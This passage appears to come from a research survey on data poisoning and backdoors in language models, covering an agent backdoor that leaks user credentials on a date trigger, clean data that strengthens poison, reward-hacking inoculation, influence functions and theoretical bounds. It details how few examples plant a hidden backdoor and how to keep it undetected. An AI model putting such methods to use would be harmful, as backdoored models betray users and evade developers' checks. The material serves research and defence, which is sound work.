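| Futurism, on Alber and colleagues | Medical misinformation, no trigger | 2,000 articles | 0.001% of tokens | Medical test models | Harmful content up 4.8% |
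| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a company, no trigger | About 520,000 tokens | 0.001% of tokens | 1.3 billion weights | Up 11.2 points, 2.3 after instruction tuning |
| Tian and Rizoiu | False capital, no trigger | 1,000 statements per fact | — | Eight models, 0.5 to 48 billion weights | Preferred in 96–100% of direct tests, game choices up 1.7–14.4 points |
| Tian and Rizoiu | False arson story, no trigger | 100 passages | 1.76% of tokens | Qwen3.5 | 15 of 36 answers, against 1 of 36 |

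## Does adding clean data dilute the poison?

Extra clean data never makes a mean or a median easier to break. Training is different, because clean examples can also teach a model when to show the behaviour the attacker planted.

### An agent trained with more or less clean data

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, planted a backdoor in agents that do software tasks by issuing commands. The trigger is a 2026 date in the instructions that precede the user's request. When it appears, the agent issues the command the user needs and a second one that sends the user's credentials to the attacker. They turned each training conversation into two examples, a benign one with an earlier date and a poisoned one with a 2026 date and the extra command.

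The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 161 times to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. Across these runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent issued the malicious command on at least 90% of triggered requests. It never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it often installed with about 1,000 or more.

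| Poisoned share of the data | Runs | Backdoor installed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 |

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the data, which matches what Souly and colleagues found for other backdoors. The table alone is weak evidence for this. The installation rate mostly rises with the share, since runs with more poisoned examples also tend to have a larger share, and the dip at 35–45% is based on only 17 runs. The failures at 49% are more convincing because they show that a large share is not enough when there are few poisoned examples.

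Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost equal, so a developer watching the loss could not have told which models had the backdoor.

The benign examples mainly affected what the agent did without the trigger. The next table covers the 63 runs that installed the backdoor. A backdoor counts as hidden if the agent issued the malicious command on at most 2% of ordinary requests.

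| Benign examples | Backdoors installed | Hidden | Median rate of the command without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With few benign examples, the agent learned to send the credentials almost every time, which anyone checking its commands would soon notice. The backdoor stayed hidden in 31 of the 36 runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, but in only 7 of the 27 runs where they did. Clean data therefore helped the attacker by tying the behaviour to its trigger. The sweep covered only one model and one attack.

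### Poison that works only when diluted

Clean data can also determine whether a backdoor appears at all. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) names this effect after homeopathy, whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't visibly show it. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies made up of numbers, so no example contained a German word. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists and gave it everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story.

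The model never answered in German after training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone. After training on those lists plus 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name Michael, and never when it didn't.

Adding clean data also lengthens training, so Clarke and colleagues checked whether the extra steps were responsible. They trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and the rate stayed at 0%. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate never rose above 4%. They ran these checks only against the largest mixture.

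Another test kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison, and fell back to 0% with 100% poison. In a second set of runs, the rate again rose and then fell, but it peaked at 35% poison and was only 36.7% at 30% poison, so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain.

### Birds, reward hacking and digits

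The effect does not depend on subliminal learning. In one experiment's poisoned examples, Michael asked for the name of a bird and got an obsolete one from an 1838 book. Earlier work had found that training on such answers can make a model talk as if it were living in the 19th century. With the 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10% of answers to Michael on other subjects took on this 19th-century perspective. Adding 20,000 clean examples with current bird names raised the rate to 72% for Qwen3-8B and 77% for Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model.

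These rates are probably too high, because a language model scored the answers leniently. When a person checked 220 of the Gemma answers it had counted, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century character. Training length does not explain the pattern. With 5,000 training examples in each case, Qwen's rate was about 40% when 200 were poisoned and at most 4.9% when all were.

The reward-hacking experiment involved more harmful behaviour. Reward hacking means gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task well. Each poisoned example paired a reward-hacking answer with an inoculation prompt, which openly asks for the bad behaviour so that the model will not show it when it isn't asked to. The clean examples paired ordinary answers with an ordinary prompt. Clarke and colleagues then asked the model unrelated questions and counted harmful or hostile answers.

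Under the inoculation prompt, the untrained model gave such answers 4.3% of the time, a model trained only on poison 6.7%, and a model trained on 20% poison 15.7%. One answer advised simply waiting after a four-year-old might have swallowed a button battery. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed near 4%. Every training set had 970 examples, so all the trained models took the same number of steps.

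The last experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. They also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. After training, the network classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, even though the number of training steps was fixed, so the network was trained on each poisoned image about 8 times instead of 38.

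For the digits that the attacker had poisoned (0 to 4), however, the network classified patched images as 7 almost every time, with or without clean data. Without clean data, it also classified 83.5% of unpatched images of these digits as 7, and adding clean images removed that error. This resembles *SilentCall*, where the test requests were of the same kind as the poisoned ones and clean data only made the backdoor more selective. The attacker seems to need clean data when the trigger has to work on inputs unlike the poisoned examples.

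### Telling the trigger from the task

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a method that fits weights to data while penalising large weights. Every poisoned list contains both the number task and the name Michael, so these lists alone don't establish whether the task or the name predicts the German trait. Clean lists contain the task without the name or the trait, which rules out the task as the predictor.

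Let the full trait have size 1. Let t be the part that the model attributes to the task and g the part it attributes to the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the fit minimises, on average,

$$n_p(1-t-g)^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,t^2 + c\,g^2$$

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The numbers a and c are the penalties for using the task and the trigger, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The model assumes that a is much smaller than c, because the task is a stronger feature of the prompt than a single name and so needs a smaller weight to produce the same change. The solution for the trigger is

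$$g = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

An everyday question from Michael contains the name but not the number task, so only g affects the answer. With a = 1, c = 10 and q = 1, the formula gives:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Attributed to the task (t) | Attributed to the trigger (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
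| 10 | 99 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

Using a hundred times more poison barely changes g, but adding nine clean examples quadruples it. With the total fixed at 100 examples, g is 0.47 at 10% poison, 0.72 at 50% and 0.09 at 100%, which reproduces the rise and fall.

Measurements of hidden states support this account. In a model trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, the hidden states shifted slightly towards German for every name, but not enough to change the answers. In a model trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones, the shift was about six times as large for Michael and nearly absent for other names.

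The formula fits less well in other respects. It puts the peak at 50% poison when the clean task is identical to the poisoned one, and lower when the tasks are less similar. A peak at 30% implies a q of about 0.18, which seems low for clean requests that differ from the poisoned ones mainly in the name. The formula also implies that poison alone never works. Yet Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without clean data, and did so every time with 200,000. Finally, the formula doesn't explain why the effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the usual training algorithm, which adapts its step size for each weight, with plain gradient steps.

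### Which clean data strengthens the poison

Clean examples worked best when they matched the poisoned ones in everything except the trigger and the trait. In the bird experiment, modern names for the same birds worked better than names of other birds, and general instructions had almost no effect. In the digit experiment, 9,000 extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%. General instructions also failed completely in the German experiment, except when they replaced half of the clean lists, which lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers.

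The match did not always have to be close. In the reward-hacking experiment, the rate of harmful answers was 6.7% with poison alone. Adding a common set of general instructions raised it to 9.7%. With school maths problems instead, the rate was 6.0%.

Enough clean data can weaken even a matched mixture. With 500 poisoned lists, the rate of German answers reached 10% to 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but at most 2% with 200,000, where only about one batch in three contained a poisoned list. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the rate did not fall even with 400,000 clean ones.

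Clean examples that contain the trigger should weaken the poison, because they show the trigger without the behaviour. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* similarly reports that putting the inoculation prompt on harmless examples by mistake could reduce the unwanted behaviour under that prompt. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately add clean examples that contain it.

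Clean data can dilute the poison when there is no trigger. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, which makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects too. Their two triggers were an instruction to be malicious and a meaningless tag.

| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Clean examples | Harmful answers with the trigger | Harmful answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
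| 1,500 | None | 0 | — | 19–25% |
| 1,500 | None | 30,000 | — | 3–6% |
| 1,500 | Malicious instruction | 30,000 | 49–54% | 3–5% |
| 6,000 | Meaningless tag | 30,000 | 39–44% | At most 4% |

The untrained model's rate was 4.8%, so clean data removed nearly all of the effect when the poisoned data had no trigger. When the poisoned data had a trigger, the model still gave harmful answers, but only when the prompt contained the trigger.

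*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack that needs no trigger. It makes a model fond of something, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, through examples that barely mention it. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000, so they conclude that the percentage of poisoned examples matters rather than the number. The results would look the same if 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough for the full effect. Still, a reader's comment on their post offers a plausible reason why this attack would differ from a backdoor: all the clean data counteracts a general change in attitude, while clean data without a rare trigger doesn't counteract a backdoor.

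### No single threshold fraction

In the German experiment with 30,000 examples, the attack reached a 50% success rate with 30% poison, but not with 0% or 100%. Capture therefore has an upper as well as a lower limit on the poisoned fraction. A single threshold would make sense only if capture became more likely as the fraction rose.

Adding clean data can also reduce the number of poisoned examples needed. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German 33% of the time after training on 650 poisoned lists and 70% after 1,500, so the capture threshold for a 50% rate lies between those two counts. Without clean lists, 100,000 poisoned ones were too few to reach that rate.

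Controlling more of the data still leaves an attacker no worse off, because one who supplies all 30,000 examples can write 70% of them as clean contrast. The upper limit applies to one kind of poisoned example, whereas a worst-case breakdown point assumes the attacker can choose every item they control. If the developer already has plenty of similar clean examples, those provide the contrast, and the attacker needs to add only the poison.

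A developer who tests a new batch of data by training on it alone could therefore miss the danger. The 5,000 poisoned lists would pass that test, and anyone reading them would see only numbers. A better test would mix the batch with the data the developer plans to use, but the developer would still have to try the right trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as unusual templates, before mixing data from different sources. They have not tested this as a defence, though removing the names from all the lists eliminated the German answers in all nine settings they tried.

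The evidence so far comes mostly from two small language models, and the researchers usually trained only a small set of added weights. When they trained all of Gemma's weights, the model also learned the backdoor, but in six of nine runs it lost the backdoor later in training. Nobody has yet tested whether clean data strengthens poison in this way during pretraining or in larger models.

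## Can influence functions predict what poisoned training data will do?

Measuring a capture threshold requires retraining a model for each amount of poisoned data tested. Pallakonda and colleagues trained one small model 161 times to study a single backdoor. Influence functions could be a shortcut, because they use a single trained model to estimate how an output would change if one training example had more weight, less weight or none.

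### From one example to one output

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the statistical idea described earlier to trained models. Suppose training finds the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta)$$

At the minimum the slope is zero, so ∇L(θ̂) = 0. If one example z now gets extra weight ε, the minimum moves to new weights θ_ε, where

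$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(z, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

For small ε the weights barely move. The first term is then about H(θ_ε − θ̂), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ̂. The second term is about ε∇ℓ(z), with the gradient taken at θ̂. Solving for the movement gives

$$\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

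Let f be any output that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the log-odds of the attacker's answer, and let ∇f be its gradient. Adding one copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/n, so f changes by about

$$I(z) = -\frac{1}{n} \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

The gradient ∇ℓ(z) gives the direction in which z shifts the weights, H measures how strongly the rest of the data limits that shift, and ∇f measures how much the output changes with the weights. Removing z changes f by about −I(z), and replacing it with a poisoned example z′ changes f by about I(z′) − I(z).

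This also gives an estimate of the threshold. Suppose f has to rise by Δ before the system gives the attacker's output. Rank the possible changes to the data by their influence, largest first, and add them up until they reach Δ:

$$\hat m = \min\Big\{m : \sum_{i=1}^{m} I_{(i)} \ge \Delta\Big\}$$

### A regression with one weight

A model that predicts y as θx learns θ = 2 when trained by least squares on 100 identical examples with x = 1 and y = 2. With the loss ½(y − θx)², H is the average of x², which is 1.

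An attacker replaces some of these examples with ones that have x = 2 and y = 0. At θ = 2, each new example has a loss gradient of 8, while each example it replaces has a gradient of zero because the model fits it perfectly. The formula therefore predicts that each replacement lowers θ by 0.08. The exact value of θ after m replacements is 2(100 − m)/(100 + 3m).

| Examples replaced | Predicted θ | Exact θ |
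|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.86 |

The predicted change is 3% too large at 1% contamination and 60% too large at 20%. The formula predicts that an attacker would need 13 replacements to reach θ = 1, but the actual number is 20. For θ = 0 it predicts 25, but the attacker would have to replace all 100.

The estimate fails because it keeps H at 1, although the 20 poisoned examples raise the average of x² to 1.6. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (Lyu, Jang and colleagues, 2023) uses the Hessian of the edited dataset instead. Here that predicts the change exactly, as 1.6 / 1.6 = 1.0, but only because the curvature of this squared loss doesn't depend on θ, which isn't true of a neural network's loss.

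The original formula can also underestimate the effect of poisoned examples. If a defender starts from the model with 20 poisoned examples, where θ = 1, the formula predicts that removing one raises θ by 0.025. Removing all 20 should then raise θ to 1.5, but it actually restores the original value of 2.

### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

Influence estimates worked well in a study of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. The site turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a score θ_i and sets the probability that i beats j to σ(θ_i − θ_j).

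In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to drop to change the top model. Trying every small set of votes is impossible, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models' scores, dropped the votes with the largest combined influence, and recalculated the scores exactly. In a historical dataset of 57,477 votes, dropping just two (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

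GPT-4-1106-preview lost both votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large influence because, in the Bradley–Terry model, a vote pulls on the scores in proportion to the difference between the result and its predicted probability. If a model is predicted to win 90% of the time, a loss pulls nine times as hard as a win.

Two votes among 57,477 can't move a score far, but they changed the ranking because the top two scores were almost equal. The number of votes needed is roughly the gap between the scores divided by the influence of each vote, so a few votes can be enough even in a large dataset if the gap is small. On MT-bench, where experts judge answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the top model took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%.

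Huang and colleagues recalculated the scores, so their result doesn't depend on the approximation. It proves that someone able to delete votes would need to delete at most two. When the method finds no set of votes that would work, one may still exist. Adding votes is a different attack. They cite work by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred injected votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings.

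The Bradley–Terry model is close to the best case for influence functions because its loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), the fit runs to completion, and each language model has only one score.

### Why deep networks are harder

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached its minimum. Koh and Liang tested logistic regression on handwritten digits, which meets both conditions, and found that the predicted changes closely matched the actual changes after removing a single example and retraining. Neural networks generally meet neither condition.

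Model size is the most obvious obstacle. The Hessian H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it has 10¹⁸ entries and is too large to invert directly. Approximations have made the calculation feasible. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The previous record was an image model with 300 million.

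The influence-function formula divides by curvature, so its predictions can be unreliable in directions where the loss is nearly flat or curves downward. Where the curvature is 0.001, the formula multiplies the gradient by 1,000, and a tiny error in the gradient becomes a large predicted movement. If the curvature is −0.001, the predicted movement also has the wrong sign. Damping, the usual remedy, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. Adding 0.01 would reduce the factor of 1,000 to about 91, which is more stable but departs from the derivation. A small constant is not always enough. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports an image classifier with a curvature of about −5 in one direction, far too negative for its regularisation of about 0.0001 to offset.

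**The path of training.** Schioppa and colleagues prove that, even without convexity, the changed loss has a stationary point near the original one if H is invertible, and the formula approximates that point. But retraining may end up somewhere else, because a small change in the data alters every later step, and the difference between the two runs grows faster than linearly with the number of steps. In their experiments on language and image models, the predictions became less accurate as training went on. They conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited number of extra training steps, but not, in general, the effect of retraining.

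Randomness makes prediction even harder. In Pallakonda and colleagues' agent experiments, changing only the random seed could change whether the backdoor took hold, so no single prediction can be right for every seed.

**Groups of examples.** Adding up influences assumes that examples don't affect one another's contributions. For a set S of poisoned examples, a more complete description of the attack's strength R would be

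$$R(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in S}} b_{ij} + \cdots$$

where a_i is the separate effect of example i, and b_ij is the extra effect of having both i and j. If b_ij is negative, the two examples are partly redundant, like the two planted passages in the retrieval example. If it is positive, they reinforce each other. A sum of influences contains only the a_i.

These interactions can be large. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) built sets of poisoned examples, adding one example at a time, for a backdoor that makes an 8-billion-weight Llama model refuse harmless requests. Their best set succeeded 0% of the time with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. A jump like this could happen even if the log-odds simply added up, because the model doesn't refuse until refusal becomes its most likely answer. But in that case, four copies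 of the best single example would have been at least as strong as any other set of four, and they never succeeded.

### Tests on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-weight models on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples. They then checked whether the training example with the highest influence on a model's harmful answer was itself harmful. The table compares the best of three influence methods with a simpler method that looks for training examples with similar hidden states.

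| Harmful share of the data | Llama 2, influence | Llama 2, similarity | Mistral, influence | Mistral, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 98% | 93% | 100% |
| 25% | 53% | 98% | 35% | 98% |
| 8% | 7% | 98% | 21% | 96% |

When 8% of the examples were harmful, the influence methods did no better on Llama 2 than picking at random. Small shares like this are the ones that matter for poisoning. The similarity method also missed most of the harmful examples for Mistral, including only 16% of them in its top 20.

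This test plausibly assumes that the harmful examples were the influential ones, but it does not measure their actual influence. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used a stricter design in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern to see which abilities depended on those sentences, then checked whether influence scores identified those sentences. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern, and the results varied with the method and the model's size.

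*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) validated its scores by training 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed. It cautions that this check does not show that the scores predict how large the effect of retraining will be. It adds that the scores may miss redundancy, where nothing changes until a whole group is removed.

The most direct test of influence functions is to change the training examples they score highest and train again. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* with four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, aiming to change how often a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest scores. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight, the changes that influence functions are meant to describe, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction.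 Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers changed the behaviour strongly in whichever direction the researchers chose, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

Rewriting an example replaces its gradient with a new one, so the original's influence score does not estimate the rewritten version's effect. The influence scores seem to have identified questions where a different answer would matter, but unevenly. In a follow-up on refusing harmful requests, rewriting influential examples to weaken refusals cut one model's score on the HarmBench safety test from 0.84 to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for random examples. On another test, the choice of examples made almost no difference, with scores of 0.33 for influential examples and 0.35 for random ones.

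### Poisoning by small edits

An attacker can also use influence functions to decide how to alter existing data. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made subtle changes to 100 of 45,000 training images, or 0.2%, to make the classifier put a particular test image in a class they chose. None of the edited images showed the behaviour they wanted to cause.

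The target class became more probable in all 2,000 experiments, and the classifier predicted it in 37% of them, up from 10% before the edits. The starting figure was 10% because the researchers tried all ten classes for each image, including the one the classifier already predicted. In the 1,800 experiments where the classifier had initially predicted another class, the edits changed its prediction to the target class 547 times (30%).

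For comparison, they replaced 100 training images with mislabelled copies of the test image. These copies worked better overall than the subtle edits, but the edits rivalled them in some experiments and were much more effective than a single mislabelled copy.

The edits had an advantage that a real attacker might not have, because the classifier trained normally for nine epochs, or passes through the data, and the edited images were added only in the tenth. The effect shrank when Rosser and colleagues started retraining earlier, as one would expect if influence predictions fade. Edits designed for one type of network sometimes worked on another, but the effect was usually weaker.

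Results on text were much weaker. The researchers edited 100 stories, 0.16% of those used in the last stage of training, to make a language model with 8 million weights name one animal instead of another. The intended animal usually became more probable, but on average the edits changed which one the model preferred at only 0.1% of the relevant positions. Rosser and colleagues see no good evidence that such attacks would still work after full pretraining or later stages.

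### The same number of examples, different results

Most experiments choose their poisoned examples at random from a larger pool. Muhamed and colleagues show that this can greatly underestimate the danger. They kept the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and varied only which poisoned examples they used. The table gives success rates for three backdoors with 100 to 200 clean examples. The last three columns show results for the best set each method found with the same budget of 1,500 fine-tuning runs.

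| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Average random set | Random search | Influence scores | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 4 | 4% | 39% | 58% | 72% |
| Giving a destructive command | 5 | 39% | 76% | 68% | 92% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 2 | 28% | 52% | 41% | 67% |

The learned search uses earlier runs to predict the strength of whole sets, so it can account for interactions among examples. By contrast, choosing sets by influence score did no better on average than random search. In tests on a smaller model, expanding the pool from 900 to 50,000 examples let the researchers find sets with higher influence scores, but the attack's success rate fell from 36% to 16%.

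With a larger fine-tuning set of 900 clean examples, nine poisoned examples made the model refuse 20% of triggered requests when they were chosen at random and 80% when the learned search chose them. Testing only random sets could therefore suggest that a 50% success rate requires more than nine poisoned examples, when nine or fewer are enough. Other thresholds measured with randomly chosen poison may also be too high.

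These thresholds also depend on the training algorithm. The researchers doubled the clean data but kept the poisoned examples that the learned search had selected. The attacks then failed completely when every training step used all the data. With small batches, as in most real training, the success rate still reached 71% in some runs.

### Tracing an attack back to its source

Defenders usually start with a wrong output and want to know which training examples caused it, but influence scores alone are often too noisy to identify them. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes one input that shows the attack, gives it a random label, blurs, rotates or recolours it, and measures how the scores change. These changes break the input's connection to the poison, so the influence of poisoned examples drops consistently, while that of clean examples mostly does not. The method flags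 examples whose influence drops under nearly all the changes, and the defender retrains without them.

The researchers tested this on image classifiers, with three attacks on each of two datasets. Retraining brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases, while ordinary influence scores did so in three.

The method also flags many clean images. Across its results, between 2% and 37% of the flagged images were poisoned. Test accuracy still barely changed, because the datasets had plenty of clean images to spare.

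The Witches' Brew attack alters training images imperceptibly, keeps their correct labels, and aims to make the classifier get one particular test image wrong. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had altered 500 images, of which *Delta-Influence* found only about 97. Removing the flagged images and retraining ended the attack, whereas removing the other 403 poisoned images had no effect on it, so most of the poison apparently contributed little. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the first retraining also left out some 2,800 clean images flagged by mistake. Another attack, which hides a faint pattern in the images, continued to work unless the defender removed nearly all of the poison.

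The defender needs at least one input that shows the attack, so the method can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. The tests covered only image classifiers.

### From a slope to a threshold

Researchers can use an influence estimate to pick a small set of examples that might change the output. If retraining confirms that the set does change it, the threshold is at most the size of that set, as with the two votes on Chatbot Arena. This works even if the estimate is wrong about nearly everything else.

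A lower limit would require a bound on the error. Lyu and colleagues prove one for the removal of examples. Applied to the version of the formula that uses the edited dataset's Hessian H, it is

$$|\text{error}| \le \frac{C}{\sigma} \cdot \frac{K}{2}\, \lVert H^{-1} g \rVert^2$$

Here g is the sum of the removed examples' gradients divided by n, C bounds how sensitive the output is to the weights, K bounds how fast the curvature changes, and σ is the smallest curvature in any direction. Removing twice as many similar examples doubles g and roughly quadruples the bound. For a small convex model, the bound could in principle rule out capture by a few deletions. The proof requires σ to be positive throughout a region that contains both the original and the retrained model. Language models have many directions with almost no curvature and some with negative curvature, so the bound gives no guarantee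 for them.

A slope measured on clean data also can't reveal a threshold that depends on how examples combine. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, clean lists of numbers made poisoned ones far more effective, and adding up each example's separate influence leaves out that interaction.

Another problem is the factor 1/n in the formula. If the gradients and the curvature stayed the same, doubling the clean data would halve the influence of each poisoned example. The attacker would then need about twice as many poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that the number needed stayed roughly constant as the clean data grew.

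## Why can a fixed number of poisoned examples be enough?

Souly and colleagues found that roughly the same number of poisoned documents worked regardless of how much clean text the model was trained on. Learning theory, however, usually measures poison as a fraction of the training data, and its classic results limit the harm that a small fraction can do, which suggests that adding clean data should protect a model. The theorems and the experiments can both be right because they concern different errors.

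### What a small fraction rules out

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner whose examples are honest with probability 1 − β. The rest come from an attacker who knows the correct rule and may supply any example at all. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε unless

$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

So a learner that has to be right 90% of the time can withstand at most about 9% bad data.

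The attacker succeeds by making two possible truths produce the same training data. Suppose a spam filter learns from 1,000 honest emails, including 100 newsletters correctly labelled as spam. An attacker adds 100 newsletters labelled as legitimate, which make up 9.1% of the resulting 1,100 emails. The training data would be identical if newsletters were legitimate and the attacker had added the ones labelled as spam. Whichever label the filter assigns to newsletters could therefore be wrong for all of them, and they make up 10% of honest email.

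A learner can nearly reach this limit by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. If a fraction η of the examples is poisoned, its error is at most about η/(1 − η). *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) constructs a learner that halves this bound by randomising some of its predictions, and no learner can do better. In the spam example, flipping a coin for each newsletter gives an error of 5% instead of a possible 10%.

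The error in the theorem is an average over inputs like those in the clean data. Kearns and Li remark that a learner can ignore extremely unlikely examples because they add almost nothing to this average. An input with a trigger that never occurs in clean data adds nothing, so a model could give the attacker's output whenever the trigger appeared and still have an error of zero. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the smallest poisoned share that planted a backdoor was 0.00016% of the tokens. If the theorem applied to language models, that share could cause an average error of only about 0.00016%, but the backdoor could still work every time.

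Overall damage does shrink as the poisoned fraction falls. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) pretrained language models with different fractions of random poison and compared each with a clean model of the same size and training length. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned fraction and C and a are fitted numbers.

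In a smooth model, the exponent a should be 2, because the weights shift in proportion to ε and the clean loss, which is flat at its minimum, rises with the square of that shift. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suggest that this is because rare examples carry much of the information in the data, but this remains a hypothesis for language models.

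### Aiming at one input

An attacker may care about the error on a single input instead of the average error. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, let the attacker replace a fraction η of the training data to cause an error on one test input, which the learner doesn't know in advance. If some rule available to the learner fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest achievable error is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way.

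Flexible models have a large d, so this guarantee can be very weak. If d is 1,000 and the unknown constant is 1, poisoning just 0.1% of the data raises the limit to 100%.

Still, dη goes to zero when clean data dilute a fixed number of poisoned examples. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) cites a more general result by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody that learning remains possible if the poisoned fraction shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. These theorems don't contradict the experiments, because they assume that the test input comes from the same distribution as the clean data. More clean data therefore add evidence about such inputs, but no examples of a trigger that only the attacker uses.

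### A calculation along the trigger's direction

A small ridge regression shows how the number and the fraction are related. It is an illustration and does not describe any particular experiment.

Suppose one of the numbers that describe an input measures how strongly the trigger is present, and let w be the weight that a linear model gives to this number. In each of m poisoned examples the trigger has strength 1, and the attacker wants it to add 1 to the output. In the n clean examples, the mean square of the trigger's strength is s², and the trigger should add nothing. With a penalty λ on the summed loss, training minimises

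$$m(1-w)^2 + n s^2 w^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{m}{m + n s^2 + \lambda}$$

Take m = 250, n = 100,000 and λ = 10. If clean data never contain the trigger, s² is zero and w is 0.96, so the attacker gets nearly the full effect. If s² is 0.01, w is only 0.20.

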